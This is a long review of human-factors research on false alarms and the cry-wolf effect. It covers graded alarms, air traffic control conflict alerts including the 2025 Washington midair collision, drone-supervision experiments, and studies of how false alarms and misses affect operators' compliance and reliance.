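If people respond according to what they believe the PPV is, raising that estimate could get more responses. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tried this in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995) by telling people that alarms were more reliable than they were. Wiczorek and Manzey's correlation suggests why this could work for a while, but people in the Berlin experiments estimated the PPV quite accurately after 100 containers with feedback. An operator who soon learns whether each alarm was true would realize the claim was false, and might then doubt other things the employer said.

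Manzey and colleagues prefer to take the decision away from the operator. If more than half of a system's alarms are correct and nobody can check them, they see no real need to involve a person, because people respond to nearly every such alarm anyway. If a smaller share is correct and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, they recommend a binding order to respond every time. Airline pilots already follow such a rule when the cockpit system warns of an impending collision.

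A third approach is for the alarm to show how likely it is to be true. A graded or "likelihood" alarm has two or more thresholds. Weak evidence sets off a warning, often in amber, and strong evidence sets off a full alarm in red. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people who used these alarms answered more of the true alerts and fewer of the false ones.

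Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm system with a graded one in a simulated plant with 60 people. Both systems gave alerts for the same containers, but the graded one divided its 68 alerts into 52 warnings and 16 alarms, and 14 of the 16 alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alerts, they complied with about two thirds of those from the ordinary system. With the graded system, they complied with 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. When participants could check, those with the ordinary system checked 92% of its alerts. Those with the graded system checked warnings just as often but only 37% of the alarms. They made about as many wrong decisions as the other group but had more time to place orders.

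Graded alarms moved the cry-wolf effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert does less harm but still some. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from grading in their cockpit experiment, although their graded alerts reflected how close the other aircraft would come, which is not quite the same as how likely the alert was to be true.

A later experiment suggests that raising an alarm's threshold can work better than adding warning levels. *Do We Really Need More Stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared three-level and four-level systems with two ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold and a PPV of 43%, the other with a higher threshold and a PPV of 69%. Of the containers, 30% were faulty, and participants couldn't check them. The higher-threshold alarm missed more faults by itself, but the people who used it let the fewest faulty containers through because they answered every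 alarm. In the four-level group, ten of the 14 participants ignored most of the lowest-level warnings, which in effect raised the threshold.

An operator who ignores many alerts from a more sensitive alarm can end up repairing fewer faults. If the scores of sound and faulty containers follow two bell curves of equal width, the low-threshold alarm would catch about 29 of the 30 faults and the higher-threshold alarm about 22. Someone who answers a random 43% of the low-threshold alarms would repair only about 12 faulty containers, while someone who answers every higher-threshold alarm would repair all 22.

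Raising the threshold works when real events are common, as they nearly always are in the laboratory. But with the same sensor and one faulty container in 1,000, a threshold high enough to give a PPV of 69% would miss more than 99% of the faults, so designers shouldn't always raise it.

### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Even in Manzey and colleagues' 10% group, 5 containers in every 100 were faulty and a block of 100 took about 13 minutes, so participants had a true alarm about every three minutes. An operator outside the laboratory may wait months or years for one, and many will never have one. Experimenters need frequent events, because otherwise a session of an hour or two would produce nothing to measure. But a low PPV may not feel the same to operators when alarms are frequent as when they are rare. Also, none of the groups had a PPV below 10%, though many warnings of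 rare threats do.

The stakes were also small, and clearer than in real life. Students lost two points for passing a bad container and two for a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the students to ignore more alarms at middling PPVs than people would in a job where a miss could kill someone. But responding took the students only a couple of clicks, whereas in real jobs it can take a lot of work, so operators may comply with fairly reliable alarms less often than the students did.

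The check in the simulated plant was also better than most real ones, because it took seconds and was never wrong, unlike the kits that troops used to test M8A1 alarms. Manzey and colleagues leave open how conclusive a check must be to prevent the cry-wolf effect. But people who work with alarms for a living may have better evidence than a menu in a simulated plant can provide. Air traffic controllers, for instance, can usually see the traffic themselves.

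## Conflict alerts in air traffic control: a test for the cry-wolf effect at work

American air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, counted 14,968 of these alerts in 68 hours of heavy traffic at five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. About 19 alerts sounded every hour in the sectors (blocks of airspace) it studied more closely, mostly ones with many alerts.

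*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records from five facilities to test whether controllers had stopped paying attention to alerts because so many were false. The FAA requested the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or responded to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had reached similar conclusions in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006.

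### What the alert predicts

The computer projects each aircraft's path forward for a set period, called the look-ahead time, and sounds the alert if any two aircraft would come too close. According to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, the first stage of the en route version projects 2.5 minutes ahead, compared with 40 seconds for the version used near airports. An alert is true if the aircraft would have lost separation, meaning come closer than the minimum distance allowed, had nobody acted. En route, that minimum is usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so most losses of separation don't come close to a collision. Because losses of separation are far more common than collisions, an alert that predicts them can be true much more often than a collision warning can.

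The projection leaves out information the controller has. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. The computer sounds an alert because its projection doesn't include the turn, but the controller can see from the flight plan that the aircraft will miss each other comfortably.

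### Five facilities compared

Wickens and colleagues examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its trajectory (counted as a response), how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. True alerts can be hard to tell from false ones because, when a controller turns an aircraft in time, the predicted conflict never happens and the analyst has to judge where the aircraft would otherwise have gone.

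They classed 47% of the alerts as false, so the PPV was 53%. A journal version of the study gives slightly different figures, with 495 alerts and 45% false. In that version, the share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across facilities.

Facilities with more false alerts did not have more non-responses to true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. According to the journal version, they did have more non-responses overall, as one would expect if controllers were not responding to false alerts. For example, if controllers everywhere responded to 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, they would not respond to about 30% of all alerts where 28% are false and about 51% where 58% are. This difference in overall response rates could be mistaken for a cry-wolf effect, even though the controllers behave identically.

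Wickens and colleagues explain the result by noting that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, which means they were finding conflicts themselves and not assuming that silence meant there were none. In the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect almost vanished when students could check an alarm, although each check took time away from their other work. Watching the traffic is a controller's main job, so controllers have done much of the checking by the time an alert sounds.

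*The Complexity of Signal Detection in Air Traffic Control Alert Situations* (Allendoerfer, Pai and Friedman-Berg, 2008) describes the controller and the computer as monitoring traffic simultaneously and independently. The two aren't fully independent, since an error in the radar data could mislead both, but the controller can also use flight plans and conversations with pilots.

### Ignoring an alert and not needing it

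Allendoerfer and colleagues had listened to recordings of controllers' radio and telephone calls from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, and counted any call that dealt with the conflict as a response. They found no response to 62% of 231 en route alerts and 44% of 376 alerts near airports. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated.

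When controllers did respond, 67% of the aircraft involved received the response before the alert sounded. Many alerts were also too short to be useful. In en route airspace, 31% lasted for a single radar update, 12 seconds or less, but Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to react.

They concluded that as many as 87% of en route alerts gave controllers no useful information. The figure appears to be the 62% with no response plus 67% of the remaining 38%. Counting that second group as useless seems to go too far, because a controller who has already mentioned a conflict to a pilot may still benefit from a reminder. For 56 of the 133 aircraft whose pilots got a follow-up call about the traffic, the first such call came after the alert. The same team's later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg,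 Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), put the unnecessary share at 62% en route and 44% near airports, counting only alerts that got no response.

Whether the unanswered alerts count as ignored depends on what an alert asks of the controller. FAA procedures required controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". A controller who looks at the two aircraft, sees that they will pass safely and does nothing has complied in full, but neither a radio recording nor a radar track will contain any sign of it. The two kinds of record also disagree about some of the responses that controllers do make:

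| What the controller does | Radio and telephone record | Radar track | Cry-wolf effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns an aircraft before the alert | Response before the alert | Change before the alert | No |
| Tells the pilots about each other but leaves them on course | Response | No change | No |
| Checks, and sees that a planned turn will separate the aircraft | No response | A change, when the planned turn happens | No |
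| Doesn't notice the alert | No response | No change | Possibly |
| Hears it and dismisses it unchecked, as probably false | No response | No change | Yes |

The second row matters most for comparing the two studies. In Allendoerfer and colleagues' sample, over 90% of the aircraft that got a response received a traffic advisory or alert, which tells a pilot where the other aircraft is, but only about a third received an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory alone wouldn't show up on radar, so Wickens and colleagues would presumably have counted many of these cases as non-responses.

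Allendoerfer and colleagues offer several harmless explanations for the controllers' silence. Just over half of the aircraft in en route alerts had some special status, for example as military flights in reserved airspace or as training flights whose movements controllers had agreed beforehand. Military aircraft often fly so close together that they stay in alert for much of the flight. These alerts are accurate, but nobody needs to separate the aircraft. In other cases the pilot may have been talking to a controller in a neighbouring sector. The researchers also accept that some controllers may not have seen or heard the alert.

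Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless warned that so many nuisance alerts make controllers trust the system less and overlook real hazards. Their evidence for this came from other fields, such as hospitals, and they acknowledged that their own data didn't measure the effect on controllers' performance. Wickens and colleagues tried to measure that effect by looking separately at the true alerts, so their study is the better test of the cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues' study is better evidence of how much interruption controllers put up with. It mentions one facility where somebody had used paper and masking tape to muffle the speaker for a different alert, the low-altitude warning.

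### What a comparison of five facilities can establish

The comparison can rule out a large effect. If controllers had matched their responses to the PPV, as most of Bliss's students did, they would have answered about 72% of true alerts at the facility with the fewest false ones and 42% at the facility with the most. With roughly 260 true alerts in the sample, or about 50 per facility, a 30-percentage-point gap should have been visible.

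The study could easily have missed a small effect. If each facility counts as one data point, a correlation across five facilities has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, which is strong, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

Facilities also differ in traffic, airspace and staff. Controllers in a busy, complicated area may get more false alerts and also watch more closely, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. No facility in the comparison had few false alerts. If a false-alert rate of 28% is enough to make controllers less responsive, and a rate of 58% has no further effect, controllers at all five facilities would respond similarly.

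The PPVs ran from 42% to 72%, so none was very low. Getty and colleagues' participants mostly responded immediately at PPVs in that range, so the controllers' behaviour doesn't conflict with the laboratory results, even if we ignore their ability to check the alerts. But we can't infer from it what they would do if only one alert in 20 were true.

A sample of ordinary alerts will also usually miss rare failures. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no operational errors after 1,573 conflict alerts, but a failure rate as high as one in 500 could quite plausibly produce none in a sample of that size. At a rate of one in 1,000, the 14,968 alerts at the five centres would have led to about 15 errors. The NTSB's 11 investigations are compatible with both studies, because accident investigators see the alerts that preceded accidents and will find failures however rare they are.

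### Evidence from other working operators

Later field evidence neither clearly confirms nor contradicts the result, and some of it comes from much less reliable systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged all but two to be false, a PPV of 0.6%. The paper warns that frequent false alerts might lead controllers to disregard the system, but a count of false alerts can't show whether they did.

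Some hospital evidence from before Wickens and colleagues' study points towards a cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. That figure is ambiguous in the same way as the controllers' 62%, because most of the alarms may have needed no response. They also cite interviews in which hospital staff said there were so many alarms that they no longer responded to every one and sometimes missed critical ones. This is closer to a real cry-wolf effect, but it relies on the staff's memories.

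The best-documented recent case in air traffic control is the collision between an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on board. In a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) reported that the conflict alert first sounded 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About six seconds later, the tower controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew's own microphone blocked part of that instruction. They replied that they could see an aircraft, and the controller left them responsible for avoiding it.

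So the controller responded to the alert promptly, but his response was weaker than procedures called for. He should have issued a safety alert, giving each crew the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or climb. The NTSB found that such an alert could have let either crew avoid the collision (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The analysis attributes his response mainly to workload and expectation. He was doing two jobs, with 12 aircraft on frequency, and the helicopter crew had already said they would keep clear of the jet. Asking a question also took less thought than composing a safety alert.

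False alerts may have played a part too. In another presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) called desensitization "a concern" because conflict alerts were common at the tower. The Washington Times (2026) reported nearly half a dozen that evening. Wilson also noted that the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. A controller used to routine alerts might well respond to a serious one with a routine question, but so might any overloaded controller, and one accident can't show which explanation is right. The accident does suggest that measuring only whether controllers respond, and how fast, can miss cases where they respond in the wrong way.

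The FAA has run an eight-week simulation of cutting the look-ahead time near airports from 40 seconds to 30 or 35. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes this as a possible way to reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. A shorter look-ahead gives aircraft more time to make planned turns before an alert sounds, but it also leaves the controller less time to respond to a real conflict. In Washington the alert left 26 seconds, only six more than the minimum that Allendoerfer and colleagues thought a controller, pilot and aircraft need to react.

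## Simulated drone missions: false alarms compared with misses

Controllers at the five radar facilities worked with whatever mixture of errors their computer made, so a comparison between facilities can't show whether false alarms or misses do more harm. An experimenter can test this by holding the number of errors constant and changing only the kind. Researchers at the University of Illinois did a series of such experiments in the mid-2000s, several with US Army funding. Christopher Wickens, who later led the air traffic control study, ran many of them with Stephen Dixon.

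The Army flew each of its Hunter and Shadow drones with two pilots and wanted one pilot to fly two or more drones. That pilot would need automation to take over some of the work, such as watching for faults on board.

### The mission

*Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes a simulator modelled on the work of Hunter and Shadow pilots. The pilot flew to a set of coordinates, circled the target there and zoomed in with a camera to answer a question about it, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera image for other targets. The pilot also had to watch four gauges, each with a white bar that drifted up and down, and report a system failure whenever a bar entered a red zone.

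In later experiments, an automated aid also monitored the gauges and sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The pilot could check whether an alert was true with a glance at the gauges, but this meant looking away from the camera image, and some failures occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested such aids on 32 people in one experiment and 24 in another. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that false alarms affect compliance, that misses affect reliance, and that the two are "relatively independent", much as Meyer's distinction predicts.

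An earlier paper of theirs, apparently on the second experiment, is in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). Pilots with the best aid, which made one false alarm and one miss, found 93% of the targets along the way, compared with 76% for pilots with no aid. Two worse aids made four errors each, one with three false alarms and a miss, the other with three misses and a false alarm.

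Pilots who were busy inspecting a target took about 14 seconds to respond to a correct alert from the false-alarm-prone aid, and only 4 seconds to respond to one from the miss-prone aid. But pilots with the miss-prone aid called up their flight instructions again 8.5 times on average, against 3 times for pilots with no aid, probably because watching the gauges made the instructions harder to remember. When the aid missed a failure during a busy period, both groups were slow to notice it, taking 26 and 23 seconds even though a failure lasted only 30.

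Afterwards, the two groups estimated their aid's reliability at 54% and 56%. A single rating of trust would therefore not have predicted that one group would answer alerts more than three times as fast as the other.

### Where the pilots looked

Response times do not show why a pilot was slow. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated the mission with 39 student pilots and tracked their eyes. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids with the same three-to-one mixtures of errors as before. The mission included ten failures.

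| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the gauges, in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Gaze on the camera image, in quiet periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

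The miss-prone aid made pilots look less at the camera image and more at the gauges. They looked at the gauges even more than pilots with no aid did, but still caught fewer failures when they were busy. When an alert did sound, they looked immediately.

Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots who had no alert. After looking, they took about 7 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group to report anything, presumably to check that the alert was true. In quiet periods, however, every group caught every failure, and all three groups with an aid were faster than the group without one. As in the Berlin chemical plant, the cry-wolf effect appeared when people had too much to do.

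Wickens and colleagues described both imperfect aids as 60% reliable because each made four errors for ten failures. By that count, nine of the false-alarm-prone aid's 12 alerts were true, a PPV of 75%. That is much better than most warnings of rare events achieve, yet pilots using this aid missed more than half of the failures when they were busy. But each pilot had only ten failures, split between busy and quiet periods, and the analysis seems to cover only about 30 of the 39 pilots. The difference between 42% and 58% is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

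One result conflicted with the idea that false alarms don't affect reliance. The aid prone to false alarms had missed only one failure, so its users had little reason to watch the gauges in quiet periods. Yet they looked at the gauges twice as much as the group with a perfect aid, and about as much as people with no aid.

### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report for the Army that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed an experiment to settle whether false alarms reduce reliance. Each participant encountered 32 automation errors instead of three or four. To measure attention continuously, they replaced the drone mission with a task in which participants used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target.

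They also had to monitor a single gauge, which was deliberately hard to read. At the start of each 30-second trial, the display gave a safe value and a range, for example 5,500 plus or minus 800. The participant had to work out the limits and report a failure if the needle went outside them. On half of the trials, the needle went outside the limits between 5 and 12 seconds in and stayed there until the participant noticed or the trial ended. Participants could make only one report per trial and couldn't take it back.

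The 32 students formed four groups of eight. One group had no aid. The others had a synthesized voice that announced failures, and the experimenters told them whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make. After 20 practice trials, each participant did 80 that counted:

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
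| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Participants' d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure after a true alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Both imperfect aids are right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The false-alarm-prone aid is always right when it is silent, so a rational participant would check the gauge only after a voice alert. The miss-prone aid is always right when it sounds, so the same participant would report a failure as soon as it sounded and watch the gauge the rest of the time.

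People with the miss-prone aid answered its alerts as fast as the perfect-aid group did, so 32 misses had not weakened their compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to answer true alerts as the perfect-aid group. They were also worse at telling failures from normal running, with a significantly lower d′ than both the miss-prone group and people with no aid. The miss-prone group's d′ was also lower than that of people with no aid, but not significantly.

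Dixon and colleagues also recorded how often participants agreed with the aid. With the false-alarm-prone aid, participants reported a failure after 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, so they missed about 3 failures and believed about 11 false alarms. With the miss-prone aid, they accepted only 5% of the misses, so they caught about 30 of the 32 failures that the aid had missed. But they also reported failures on 18% of the 40 trials when the aid was correctly silent, perhaps because they expected it to miss so many. The false-alarm-prone group made about 15 mistakes in 80 trials and the miss-prone group about 9. People with no aid had a d′ of 3.03, which corresponds to about 5 mistakes if the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

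The tracking task tested reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only from the start of each trial until the first failure or alert, while the voice was still silent. If false alarms affected only compliance, the false-alarm-prone group should have tracked as well as the perfect-aid group, but its mean error was 243. The miss-prone group's mean error was 182, which was not a statistically significant difference from the false-alarm-prone group's.

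For the other groups, Dixon and colleagues give a mean of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, but they also write that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking, so the two means are probably swapped. Either way, tracking was worse with both imperfect aids than with a perfect aid or no aid. On trials with no failure and no alert, the false-alarm-prone group again tracked significantly worse than the perfect-aid group.

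### Why the false alarms did more harm

The rules of the gauge task may be part of the reason. When the aid missed a failure, the needle stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds, so a participant who was looking elsewhere could still catch it. A participant who believed a false alarm lost the trial at once, because reports couldn't be withdrawn. In many real tasks, acting on a false alarm is also irreversible, as when a pilot swerves, but in others the miss is the error that can't be corrected.

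The effect on tracking is more surprising, because the false-alarm-prone aid's silences were always correct. Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that sudden sounds seize attention, and the group using this aid heard 72 alerts, against 40 for the perfect-aid group and 8 for the miss-prone group. They suggest testing this by giving every group the same number of interruptions. But tracking was scored before each trial's alert, and the previous alert had come at least 18 seconds before the trial began, so the distraction would have had to last at least that long.

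They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. People can discover a false alarm as soon as they check the gauge, but they may not notice a miss until the end of the trial. Repeated, obvious and annoying errors could convince people that the aid is bad in general, so that they also stop trusting its silences. The pilots' extra glances at the gauges in the eye-tracking study are consistent with this.

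The remaining explanation is that people looked at the gauge early so that they would be ready to judge the alert when it came. This makes sense in the experiment, because the safe limits changed on every trial, working them out took effort, and the voice spoke on nine trials out of ten. People preparing this way might still have been quite sure that silence meant safety. Dixon and colleagues doubt that preparation is the full explanation, since these participants decided more slowly than the other groups. But they may have been slower still without the early look, and the experiment can't show whether they would have been.

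Which explanation is right matters for design. If false alarms undermine trust in general, operators will waste effort checking for problems when the system is silent, even if alerts are rare, whereas if they are only preparing for the next alert, they should waste less effort as alerts become less frequent.

Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that compliance and reliance come from separate mental processes. False alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. A single general level of trust could produce this pattern if false alarms lowered it a lot, misses lowered it a little, and a small drop made people check for problems when the system was silent but did not make them hesitate over alerts.

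### Small groups and a 50% base rate

In a group of eight, one unusual participant can shift the average considerably. Dixon and colleagues excluded one member of the miss-prone group who had tracked extremely badly. Including that person would have raised the group's tracking error and narrowed its already uncertain advantage over the false-alarm-prone group. The evidence that false alarms did more harm is therefore weak for the tracking task, though it is fairly strong for the gauge task.

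Both aids also made more errors than most designers would accept. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 80% of trials without a failure, and the miss-prone aid caught only 20% of failures. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid had only eight trials without an alert on which to learn what its silence meant, whereas most real warning systems are silent nearly all the time. Later experiments used less extreme error rates to test whether false alarms still weakened reliance.

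The two aids were equally reliable only because failures occurred on half of the trials. If failures occurred on 1% of trials, the false-alarm-prone aid would be right 21% of the time and the miss-prone aid 99% of the time. The first would give about 79 false alarms for every true alert. The second would seem almost perfect, although it would still miss four failures in five. Whether two aids are equally reliable depends on the base rate as much as on the aids, so designers can't conclude from the experiment that misses do less harm than false alarms at a given overall reliability.

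Participants needed little help. People with no aid were already right on roughly 94% of trials, and a perfect aid raised their d′ only from 3.03 to 3.20, which is not a significant difference. An imperfect aid could therefore make performance worse but could hardly improve it much, except by freeing attention for tracking. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, used the drone simulator again but had the aid look for military targets that were very hard to detect. An aid with a reliability of only 60% improved people's performance on this task, so the crossover point, the reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without it, seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Even then, directing people's attention to a false-alarm-prone aid made the combined performance of person and machine worse.

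### A smaller change in the cockpit

Wickens and Colcombe's NASA-funded cockpit study, in which student pilots did better at the lower threshold, changed the alerts far less than Dixon and colleagues did, so the results need not contradict each other. Lowering the threshold reduced the PPV from 78% to 72% and raised the NPV from 71% to 82%, which gave pilots slightly less reason to comply with an alert and rather more reason to trust a silence. In the gauge experiment, the two aids differed by 44 percentage points on both measures.

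A separate group of 12 student pilots was tested at each threshold. They kept a cursor inside a rectangle while a new aircraft appeared on the traffic display every ten seconds. Mean tracking error was 245 with the lower threshold and 274 with the higher one, which fits the prediction that people who expect fewer misses spend less time checking. The pilots' d′ for conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, although the warning's own d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54.

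Most of that gain must have come from the pilots' own judgement. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots in the second group sometimes took about a second longer to respond, which gave the aircraft's paths time to become clearer. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the improvement. The second group may also have already been better at the task, although the two groups had similar flying experience.

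Colcombe (2006) came to the opposite conclusion about the pilots' other work in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, a doctoral dissertation that Wickens supervised. In four experiments with the same type of traffic display, aids with higher false alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate memory. Wickens and Colcombe write that a pilot who expects few misses can leave the traffic display alone for longer, but that more alerts mean more interruptions. Earlier experiments with two tasks had also given mixed results.

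Even Wickens and Colcombe advised caution about lowering thresholds much further than they had. They warned that the minor cry-wolf effect they found could become serious when the event is very rare and the PPV falls well below 50%.

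## Inspection experiments: whether false alarms also change the response to silence

In the gauge experiment, students whose aid made many false alarms tracked the ball badly even while the aid was silent, although its silences were always correct. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in inspection tasks, where a person judges a series of images with an aid's opinion on each one.

There are three accounts of how false alarms and misses affect compliance (the response to alarms) and reliance (the response to silence). Meyer's distinction, taken strictly, makes the two independent, so false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance. A second account is that people have one general level of trust in a system, so any error lowers both compliance and reliance. The gauge experiment suggested a third, in which false alarms lower both but misses lower only reliance.

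If the asymmetry is real, a designer who lowers the threshold may not gain the reliance that fewer misses ought to bring.

### Warnings that carry no information

Meyer's 2001 production experiment also found that people adjust only partly to a warning's quality. Meyer varied both that quality and how closely the display tied the warning to what students were judging.

Some of the warnings had no validity: they were equally likely to sound for harmless and real events. The PPV of such a warning equals the base rate, so the operator learns nothing from an alert. Students kept responding to these warnings throughout the experiment, and found them particularly hard to ignore when the display integrated them with the continuous information needed for the task. How people respond to an alert therefore depends partly on where it appears, as well as on its PPV.

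### One level of trust or more

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons. For each photograph, a system told them whether it had detected a weapon. The system's reliability ranged from 55% to 100%, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. This doesn't quite fit any of the three accounts, but it is strong evidence against the idea that a single level of trust governs both responses.

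In a method psychologists call state-trace analysis, each aid is a point on a graph of how much people complied with it and how much they relied on it. If one level of trust drove both responses, more trust would never reduce either, and all the points would lie on one rising curve. No aid could get less compliance than another and also more reliance. Rice found this pattern, however, when comparing false-alarm-prone aids with miss-prone ones. The gauge experiment produced no clear reversal of this kind, so a single level of trust could still explain its results.

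In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) used a similar task, modelled on a drone operator's work, to compare four theoretical models. They concluded that only a model with more than one process could explain how people behaved.

### Changing one predictive value at a time

With the aids in the gauge experiment, one kind of cue was always right. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that this might have produced the asymmetry, so they tested aids that made both kinds of error. They presented the experiment in 2012, and a longer journal account followed in 2014.

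Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurry images of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. Half the images contained a 3. Two seconds before each image, a red or green cue showed whether the aid had classified it as containing a 3. Students earned ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

Each of the four groups had a different aid. For two groups, the NPV stayed at 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the PPV stayed at 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. The published values imply roughly these counts for every 100 images:

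| PPV | NPV | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 46 | 15 | 4 | 35 | 81% |
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 2 | 5 | 48 | 92% |
| 90% | 75% | 35 | 4 | 15 | 46 | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 48 | 5 | 2 | 45 | 92% |

Most earlier studies had compared people's responses to different aids. Wiczorek and colleagues compared each person with and without an aid, using two unaided blocks of 40 images and two aided blocks of 100. Their main measure was the person's cutoff, *c*, which is how strong the evidence in the image has to look before the person reports a target:

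$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\big]$$

Here the two rates are the person's own, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower *c* means that the person reports targets more readily. Compliance is how far *c* falls after a red cue, and reliance is how far it rises after a green one:

$$\text{compliance} = c_{\text{unaided}} - c_{\text{red}} \qquad\qquad \text{reliance} = c_{\text{green}} - c_{\text{unaided}}$$

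A value of zero means that the cue made no difference.

Compliance was above zero in both groups that differed in NPV, and NPV did not significantly affect it. Reliance did depend on PPV. Students whose aid had a PPV of 95% relied on its green cues, but those whose aid had a PPV of 75% showed no significant reliance, although 90% of the green cues were correct for both groups.

Ignoring a green cue like that hurts performance. With equal payoffs, a person should report a target after such a cue only if the image is more than nine times as likely with a target as without one. For someone with an unaided d′ of 1.2, about the average for these students, that means raising *c* by about 1.8, whatever the PPV.

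Response times showed a similar but weaker effect. Students answered 0.94 seconds faster after a green cue than without an aid when the PPV was 95%, and 0.42 seconds faster when it was 75%. The smaller difference is about two and a half standard errors above zero, so on this measure reliance shrank but did not disappear, although the journal account describes it as practically no reliance. Students' confidence ratings showed no reliance in either group.

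The result for compliance is less certain than the result for reliance. With 15 students in each group, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect on compliance as large as the one on reliance, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect half that size. According to the 2014 account, the sample is too small to conclude that the NPV has no influence on compliance. The analysis also tested only the NPV's effect on compliance and the PPV's effect on reliance, neither of which a rational operator would show. The evidence that false alarms lower compliance and misses lower reliance comes from other experiments.

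No group did as well as it would have by always following the cue. The two less accurate aids had a d′ of 1.93, but students using them reached 1.46 in the last aided block, barely better than the 1.41 they had just scored without help. The two better aids had a d′ of 3.03, and students using them reached 2.33. Students were roughly 77% correct with the less accurate aids and 88% correct with the better ones, whereas always following the cue would have given 81% and 92%.

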